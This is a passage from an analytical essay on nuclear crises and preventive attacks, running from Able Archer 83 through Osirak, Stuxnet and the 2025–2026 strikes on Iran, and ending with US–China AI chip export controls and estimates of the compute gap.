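The tactical weapons were not part of the deal, because the Americans did not know about them. Moscow at first planned to leave them on the island and eventually transfer them to the Cubans. It sent Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy premier, to Havana, where he found that the Soviet Union could not control its ally. Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and told his envoy at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer, a pretext he had proposed to Moscow the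 night before. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

### The fears of 1983

By the early 1980s the two sides had roughly equal nuclear forces, but Soviet leaders expected to fall behind. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. The United States also planned to begin deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany that November. These could hit Soviet targets within minutes, and Soviet officials claimed that they could reach Moscow. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) reports that leaders of the Soviet alliance feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet force in a first strike and that missile defences would stop the rest. The Soviet Union would then have lost its secure second strike.

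Soviet intelligence had begun a project called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for such a strike. Its officers proposed to watch for full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. They could easily find signs like these in a peaceful country.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, after Soviet officers mistook it for a spy plane. On 26 September a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and did not treat the warning as real, as The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* recounts.

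From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. It included new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some aircraft taxied with dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable air units in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence records released in 2021 show that one Soviet air commander ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against matching it.

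### How close it came

A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that American actions might unintentionally have put relations between the two countries "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which obtained the report after a 12-year fight, took it as proof that the war scare was real. *Apocalypse Averted* (Kaplan, 2021) went further and said that top Soviet leaders had believed the exercise might be real.

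Miles disagreed. He traced most of the story to Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain, and found no support for it in the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its officers did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986. Soviet memoirs describe the shooting down of the airliner as the most dangerous episode of the period and do not mention Able Archer. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by the time of the exercise, told an East German colleague in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

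Miles has the better evidence about the Soviet leaders. If they had expected a nuclear attack that week, some of them would probably have remembered it. But many Soviet military and intelligence files remain closed, and Soviet forces in Germany and Poland did go on alert. The greater danger was lower in the chain of command, where Soviet officers could have mistaken an American alert in response to theirs for one of the signs of attack they had been told to look for.

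The scare also shows how fear about the long run can make a minor event dangerous. NATO held similar exercises every year, but in 1983 the Soviet officers watching expected the nuclear balance to turn against them.

### Whether wars happen by accident

The historian Geoffrey Blainey, in *The Causes of War* (1973), doubted that any war had been accidental. Leaders may misjudge a war's consequences or who will join it, but they decide to fight. In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Erik Lin-Greenberg similarly found few conflicts that had broken out without leaders' authorisation, and noted that leaders often show restraint after an incident. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) thought military mishaps could be a pretext for war but not a cause. Kennedy's response to the loss of the U-2 fits this view, as does the fact that the destruction of the Korean airliner did not lead to war.

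Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), studied failures in the American nuclear forces and was much less reassured. On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The resulting alarm triggered the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Two days later another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters tried to intercept it while American fighters with nuclear missiles took off from Alaska. On 28 October radar operators mistakenly reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone had loaded a training tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

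Sagan argued that such failures are hard to eliminate from a complex organisation, and that added safeguards can create new ways for it to fail. People caught every one of these errors, as critics can point out, but that record is weak evidence that the risk was low. The absence of nuclear war in a handful of rivalries is also weak evidence of low risk.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Blainey's evidence comes mainly from conventional wars, in which a government can lose a ship or an aircraft and then take days to decide what to do. An officer with a nuclear weapon may have minutes. If Savitsky had fired, he would have done so deliberately, falsely believing he was already at war. Blainey could count that as a decision rather than an accident, but neither government would have made it. The historical record is therefore good evidence that small incidents rarely cause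 conventional wars, but much weaker evidence about nuclear forces on alert.

### One model for three crises

Game theorists have applied one model, the Asymmetric Escalation Game, to the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, the July crisis of 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis. In the game, a challenger first decides whether to make a demand. The defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. If the defender responds in kind, the challenger can settle for a limited conflict or escalate. If the challenger escalates, the defender must back down or fight an all-out war.

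Neither side knows how far the other will go. A defender that is willing to resist may or may not be willing to fight a major war. If the defender resists, the challenger learns that an easy victory was the wrong thing to expect, and the outcome depends on what the challenger concludes from this.

| Crisis | Challenger | The defender's response | What the challenger concluded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
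| 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary | Russia conceded | Russia was too weak to resist | Russia backed down |
| 1914 | Austria-Hungary | Russia partly mobilised | Russia would probably not fight | General war |
| 1962 | Soviet Union | The United States imposed a quarantine | The United States would probably fight | Compromise |

A simplified calculation shows why the challenger's conclusion matters so much. Suppose that making the defender back down is worth 1 more to the challenger than a compromise, and that all-out war is worth m less than a compromise. If the defender will fight with probability q, escalation pays only if

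q < 1/(1 + m).

If m is 3, the challenger should escalate whenever it thinks the chance of war is below 25 per cent. If m is 99, as it might be in a nuclear confrontation, even a 2 per cent chance of war is too high. Khrushchev therefore needed much less evidence of American resolve than Austria needed of Russian resolve.

In the model, the danger in each crisis falls within a few days, when a surprised government has to reinterpret its opponent. The model does not predict the outcomes from the military balance alone. More than one pattern of play is usually consistent with rational behaviour, and choosing between them requires historical evidence about what leaders believed. The account of 1914 treats Austria's beliefs as decisive and Germany's as largely irrelevant, although Germany assured Austria of its support because it feared Russia's growth.

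The model leaves out officers who act without orders. An editor in the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history, complained that political scientists had built models of the missile crisis before the archives were open, and recalled that McNamara had come to reject the idea of crisis management. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* stresses how badly each government misread the other. Khrushchev eventually understood the quarantine correctly, but he might not have had time to act on that understanding if Savitsky had fired.

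### Hotlines, arms control and secure forces

Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had travelled so slowly during the crisis that Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance on the radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. A hotline can correct such a misunderstanding, but it cannot settle a real conflict of interest or reach a submarine captain who has lost contact with his government.

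Other agreements dealt with particular dangers. In 1972 the two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. The same promise a decade earlier might have prevented much of what alarmed Savitsky. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, limited missile defences so that each side could rely on its ability to retaliate. Reagan's missile defence programme frightened Soviet leaders partly because it threatened to undo those limits. A 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershing II missiles and their Soviet counterparts.

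The crisis also intensified the arms race. A Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in ICBMs. Both countries put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, which reduced the advantage of striking first. In 1962 the few Soviet ICBM sites had been unprotected, so Soviet commanders had more reason to fear losing their missiles if they waited to launch.

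Secure nuclear forces did not end the competition. *Nuclear Folly* and other histories show how dangerous the competition was before those forces existed, but the books discussed in *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) cast doubt on how much safer it became afterwards. Lieber and Press argued that states find it hard to make their forces secure and keep them secure, and Green examined why the United States kept competing in the 1970s despite an apparent stalemate.

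Norris thought the immaturity of the forces in 1962 had probably helped to avert war. Later, when each side's warning systems and weapons were more tightly linked to the other's, one alert could have set off another. That danger arose in October 1973, when the United States raised its worldwide alert level to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East. Soviet leaders were angry and puzzled but decided not to respond with their own alert.

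## Attacks on nuclear programmes, from Osirak to Iran

American and Soviet leaders decided against bombing China's nuclear sites largely because they feared a wider war. That fear gave other countries' programmes less protection. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

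The first target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that produced heavy water, which German scientists needed for a reactor. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. A bombing raid in November 1943 set back production by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Many later attacks also took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Israel's two peacetime raids, on Iraq and Syria, are better evidence of what happens when a state uses force only to deny a rival a technology.

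### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq bought from France in 1976. Iraq said it was for science, but Israeli leaders believed it would produce plutonium for bombs. Iranian aircraft damaged it slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Israel timed its strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor according to the reactor's construction schedule. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that Israel argued it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could cause a meltdown. Nobody thought Iraq was about to attack, so the motive was preventive rather than preemptive.

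The intelligence was open to dispute. The reactor was under international inspection, and the heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the raid. Critics have since argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had misused it.

Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned Israel, and the United States held back some aircraft deliveries for a few months. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed.

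The raid's effect on Iraq's ambitions is the most contested part of the case. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Within months Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run it. Iraq now tried to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower than making plutonium in a reactor, and wasted much of its effort. Even so, ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb.

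Defenders of the raid reply that those ten years mattered. Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a nuclear-armed Iraq might have deterred the coalition that drove it out. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making his job easier.

Braut-Hegghammer and the raid's defenders can both be right. The attack closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another. But the delay it caused would have been worth much less if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, because the war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. In 1991 American bombers missed some of Iraq's nuclear plants because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. It is uncertain whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme without the raid, once he had a working reactor.

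### Syria's reactor, 2007

In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a nuclear reactor and that North Korea had helped build it. They had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush later wrote that the US air force could have destroyed it easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before it began operating.

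Syria did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could say that the bombs had hit an unused military building. Syria bulldozed the ruins. It is not known to have tried to build another reactor, and from 2011 it was in a civil war.

The attack on Syria was the most successful of the attacks, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. Syria depended on a foreign supplier, had one essential site, and could pretend that nothing important had happened.

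### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

No single raid could have stopped Iran's programme in the same way. Iran enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate the isotope used in bombs. Its main plant was underground at Natanz, and it was secretly building another inside a mountain at Fordow.

Stuxnet was a computer worm almost certainly made by the United States and Israel, although neither has admitted it. It infected the controllers of the centrifuges at Natanz and damaged the machines by changing the speed of their rotors, while feeding normal readings to the operators. Its designers needed detailed intelligence about the plant's equipment and layout.

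Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials privately estimated that the operation had delayed the programme by eighteen months to two years. That figure is probably too high, because Iran replaced the machines and produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

Assassins also killed at least five Iranians connected with the nuclear programme between 2010 and 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. The last of them, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, had led Iran's earlier work on a warhead. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long these killings delayed the programme. After Israel killed more scientists in 2025, David Albright, a former UN inspector, argued that such attacks destroy practical know-how, even though they cannot destroy knowledge, and so make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

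Iran's responses were mostly indirect. In 2012 a computer virus wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and bombers attacked Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. American and Israeli officials held Iran responsible for these attacks.

Iran kept enriching uranium after the sabotage, and to higher levels. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, far above the level most power stations use. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran announced within two days that it would enrich to 60 per cent. The attacks were not the only reason, because Iran had been expanding its programme since 2019, after President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement that limited it. But the timing suggests that Iranian leaders raised enrichment partly in retaliation. The uranium they produced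 became the main worry in 2025.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that Iran was violating its inspection obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

Israel said Iran was close to a bomb and had secretly preserved parts of its earlier weapons effort. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA judged that Iran had stopped work on a warhead in 2003. The agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The dispute was therefore mainly about Iran's intentions.

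Israel attacked air defences, commanders and scientists as well as nuclear sites. *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, lists targets including a centrifuge factory at Karaj, a reactor at Arak and the headquarters of an organisation suspected of weapons research. On 22 June American bombers dropped GBU-57s, the largest conventional bombs designed to penetrate rock and concrete, on Natanz and Fordow, and American missiles hit Isfahan.

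The physical damage was severe. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that the sudden loss of power had probably ruined 15,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It expected Iran to build new plants rather than repair the old ones. The IAEA reported localised radioactive and chemical releases inside the sites but no increase in radiation outside them.

Officials then gave very different estimates of the delay. The estimates in the table come from Michigan Public (2025), the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* and Reuters.

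| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, first report | Delay to the programme | months |
| US director of national intelligence | Time to rebuild the three main sites | years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Delay to Iran's ability to build weapons | many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Time until Iran could resume enrichment | months |
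| Pentagon, 2 July | Delay to the programme | one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, later estimate | Time Iran would need to build a bomb | 9–12 months, up from 3–6 |

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, dismissed the first report as preliminary and low-confidence. He and Israel both had an interest in calling the operation a success, but much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Iran might need years to replace Natanz but much less time to make one bomb.

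The reason is that Iran already had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent, but the early stages take most of the effort. By the standard measure, uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the necessary work. About 170 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges could probably do the rest for one bomb in roughly a month, and a plant that small would be easy to hide.

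The later American estimate implies that the strikes gained about six months. At that rate, holding back a determined rival for ten years would take about twenty attacks, compared with two if each gained five years. By American estimates, the 2015 agreement had also lengthened the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one weapon, from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors could check that Iran was complying.

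Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, and the fighting killed about 30 people in Israel and about 1,000 in Iran. After the American strikes, Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar but gave warning first, and nobody there died. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. Iran soon suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so the attackers lost their best source of information about what had survived the strikes.

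### The war of 2026

Trump said after the strikes that they had "totally obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. In February 2026 he told Congress that Iran had restarted its programme, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The nuclear programme was only one of the two countries' reasons for attacking. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, noted that Trump also wanted to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles.

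Shortly before the war, the IAEA reported that Iran kept uranium enriched to 60 per cent in tunnels at Isfahan. Strikes in June 2025 had hit the entrances, but diplomats told The Jerusalem Post that the tunnels seemed largely unharmed. The new campaign concentrated on other targets. The Washington Examiner's *UN nuclear watchdog says Iran nuclear site damaged in strikes* (2026) reports that the IAEA confirmed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz. Israel also hit a uranium-processing plant in late March.

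After two months of war, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran would need nine to twelve months to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that this was unsurprising, because American strikes had not prioritised nuclear targets and the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. US officials considered sending ground troops to seize it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the war had still reduced the nuclear threat by weakening Iran's air defences. Weaker defences would make another attack easier if Iran tried to build a bomb, but they do not lengthen the time Iran needs to build one.

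The Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, was more positive about the combined results. He put the total delay at three to five years, but acknowledged that the uranium remained. His figure is hard to reconcile with the American estimate if both refer to the time Iran would need to build a first bomb, but it is more plausible as the time needed to restore the whole programme.

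Iran retaliated far more heavily than in 2025. It attacked Israel and several Gulf states and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption ever to the world's oil supply. It also struck the town of Dimona, and Iranian state television called the strike a response to an attack on Natanz. By November the Pentagon put the war's military cost to the United States at $48.3 billion. The two sides agreed to a truce in April and a preliminary peace deal in June, but the ceasefire collapsed in July.

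By then attention had turned to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Yeung (2026) reported in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* that Israel believed Iran had moved centrifuges and part of its enriched uranium there, and that Trump had said the United States would probably attack it soon. Ben-Yishai (2026) wrote in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* that Western intelligence had watched centrifuges arriving since autumn 2025, and that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity there, new stocks of penetrating bombs and accuracy to within metres. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reported that in September a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test weapons that might reach deeper than the GBU-57.

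The bombing does not seem to have weakened Iran's resolve. American analysts concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September they thought Iranian leaders better understood their own military strengths and the limits of American pressure, as Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported. There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. But the United States and Israel have attacked twice during negotiations, which gives Iranian leaders reason to doubt that a concession would protect them.

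In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) that Iran's highly enriched uranium had been unaccounted for since June 2025.

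### Covert sabotage and open bombing

A covert attack lets the target decide how much to admit. Iranian officials could play down the damage from Stuxnet, so they faced less public pressure to retaliate. Israel's silence about its raid on Syria eased the pressure on Syrian officials in the same way, even though Israel had used bombs. Nobody could have concealed the strikes of June 2025, and Trump announced the American ones the same night.

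Sabotage usually does less damage, however. Natanz lost about fifteen times as many centrifuges in June 2025 as it had to Stuxnet. A covert method may also stop working once the target discovers it. After researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010, Iran could clean its computers and protect them better, and anyone could study the worm's code.

Covert attacks and bombing also affected inspections differently. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Natanz while Stuxnet was active, and their centrifuge counts later helped outsiders estimate the damage. After the bombing, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged sites. Covert attacks sometimes led to restrictions too, since the law that Iran passed after Fakhrizadeh's death limited inspections.

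The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that air strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iran enriched uranium to higher levels after the sabotage of 2020–21, which suggests that covert attacks can also backfire. The covert attacks continued for about fifteen years without causing an open war, but they did not remove the reasons for one. The danger in this rivalry grew because each attack left a problem that became an argument for a larger attack.

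### What predicts an attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. It found that they did so mainly because they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. Past violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor. In 2020, other researchers repeated the calculation with the original data and got the same result for the paper's measure of violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the explanation is correct.

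The target's government also matters. Every country without nuclear weapons that Fuhrmann listed as attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies had also considered or built a bomb. Hostility seems to be necessary too. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and had poor relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war against each other, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

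More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states. This seems to conflict with the American decision not to attack China, and with India's decision not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, when Indian officials feared international condemnation. The discrepancy may arise because the study covers attacks that governments considered as well as those they carried out. Fear of the consequences can still stop leaders from ordering an attack even if it does not stop them from planning one.

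States attacked nuclear programmes 16 times between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks did delay the target's programme, though usually not by much. The wartime attacks achieved less because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target could have built a bomb. At that stage an attacker has little to destroy, but also little evidence of a threat to justify the attack to other countries.

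Three conditions made attack attractive in Iraq and Syria. Each had one essential site that aircraft could find and destroy, neither had nuclear weapons, and neither could hit back hard. Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons either, and it was less able to hit back because Israel had badly damaged its air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, the year before. But its programme was harder to destroy, because it had several sites, some deep underground, and uranium it could move by truck. By 2026 Iran had also shown that it could retaliate more powerfully by closing the Strait of Hormuz than by firing missiles.

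North Korea could retaliate against an attack even without a nuclear bomb, because its artillery could hit Seoul. In 1994 American officials considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, and William Perry, the defense secretary, later said they had been prepared to risk a war. Instead, the United States and North Korea reached an agreement that froze the programme for several years. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

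India and Pakistan could each reach the other's nuclear sites. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta, in Pakistan, but called it off at the last minute, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian facilities in 1984. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992.

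## The United States and China: AI, chips and Taiwan

The United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI by restricting what China can buy, not by using force. Both countries have nuclear weapons and are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. In late 2026 their presidents were meeting often and on friendly terms, while American officials were still adding restrictions.

### Chip controls and China's replies

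Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones and relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make them. The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in 2022, and China has responded mainly by restricting exports of metals that American industry needs.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
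| 2023 | Extends the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| December 2024 | Restricts the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Bans exports of both metals to the United States |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Soon discourages companies from buying the chip |
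| October–November 2025 | Suspends a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries | Announces much wider rare-earth controls, then suspends them for a year |
| December 2025 | Offers to license the more powerful H200 | |
| May 2026 | Confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences | |
| November 2026 | Restricts sales to overseas data centres that rent out chips | |

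The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reported that the Trump administration banned the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then reversed the ban within three months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

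The rules also had gaps. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's best chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months, though American officials disputed this. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explained that Chinese companies could also rent time abroad on chips they could not buy. The Commerce Department moved against such rentals on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the new rule covers data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026) noted that the rule leaves the commerce secretary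 wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. Officials could therefore tighten or relax it without writing a new one.

China's strongest reply has been to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that even foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export some products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Within weeks Trump and Xi agreed on a truce, and each side suspended its newest restrictions. Japan had no similar way to retaliate against the oil embargo of 1941, so it had fewer options other than giving in or fighting.

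China is also trying to replace American chips with its own. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese buyers had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Even so, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, put off selling them abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

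### The gap in computing power

The research group Epoch AI has used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much electricity its computers could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent in computing power to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. This was about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

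The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The American site has also grown. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, put it at 1,475,000 H100s. Horinger would then have about 5.5 per cent of the American site's capacity, and less than a tenth even at the top of its range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

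Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a site with about six times Horinger's current power, using only Chinese chips. Epoch AI's search may have missed the site, or most of its capacity may still have been idle, since Z.ai had switched on only part of it.

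Two wider comparisons help explain the gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares the power capacity of all data centres in the two countries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total computing power of the chips each company produces.

| Measure | Chinese figure as a share of the American one |
|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres (over 24 against 56 gigawatts) | about 43% |
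| Total computing power of new chips, Huawei against Nvidia | about 4% |
| Horinger against Colossus 2 | 5.5–7% |

China has plenty of buildings and electricity, and its main shortage is good chips. Huawei is limited most by its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these give Nvidia a lead of about 100 to 1 if Huawei relies on Chinese-made memory alone. These figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented, so the gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between the two companies.

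American policy could narrow the gap much faster than Huawei can. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would have about as much computing power as 37 sites the size of Horinger.

In the theory of preventive war, slow shifts in power are less dangerous than sudden ones, and the gap in chips is changing slowly. China is also in a different position from Japan in 1941, whose oil was running down while it waited. China gains more chip factories of its own each year, which makes it less vulnerable to the next American restriction even if the gap doesn't close.

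China's AI can be strong even with a smaller share of computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips. Those chips were about a third as fast as an H100, so Horinger has roughly ten times the capacity that produced GPT-4. Everlyn and colleagues place Chinese models at the frontier of global competition.

### What each government says it wants

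American leaders openly describe the competition as a race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CSIS argues that the export controls are primarily about the advanced AI systems that need semiconductors, rather than the semiconductors themselves.

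In a 2017 plan, the Chinese government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, with targets for how widely people and businesses adopt it. Neither plan makes reaching AGI before the United States a national goal.

DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Chinese government supports both companies, and it could also be running a secret programme of its own, as it did to build its first nuclear bomb.

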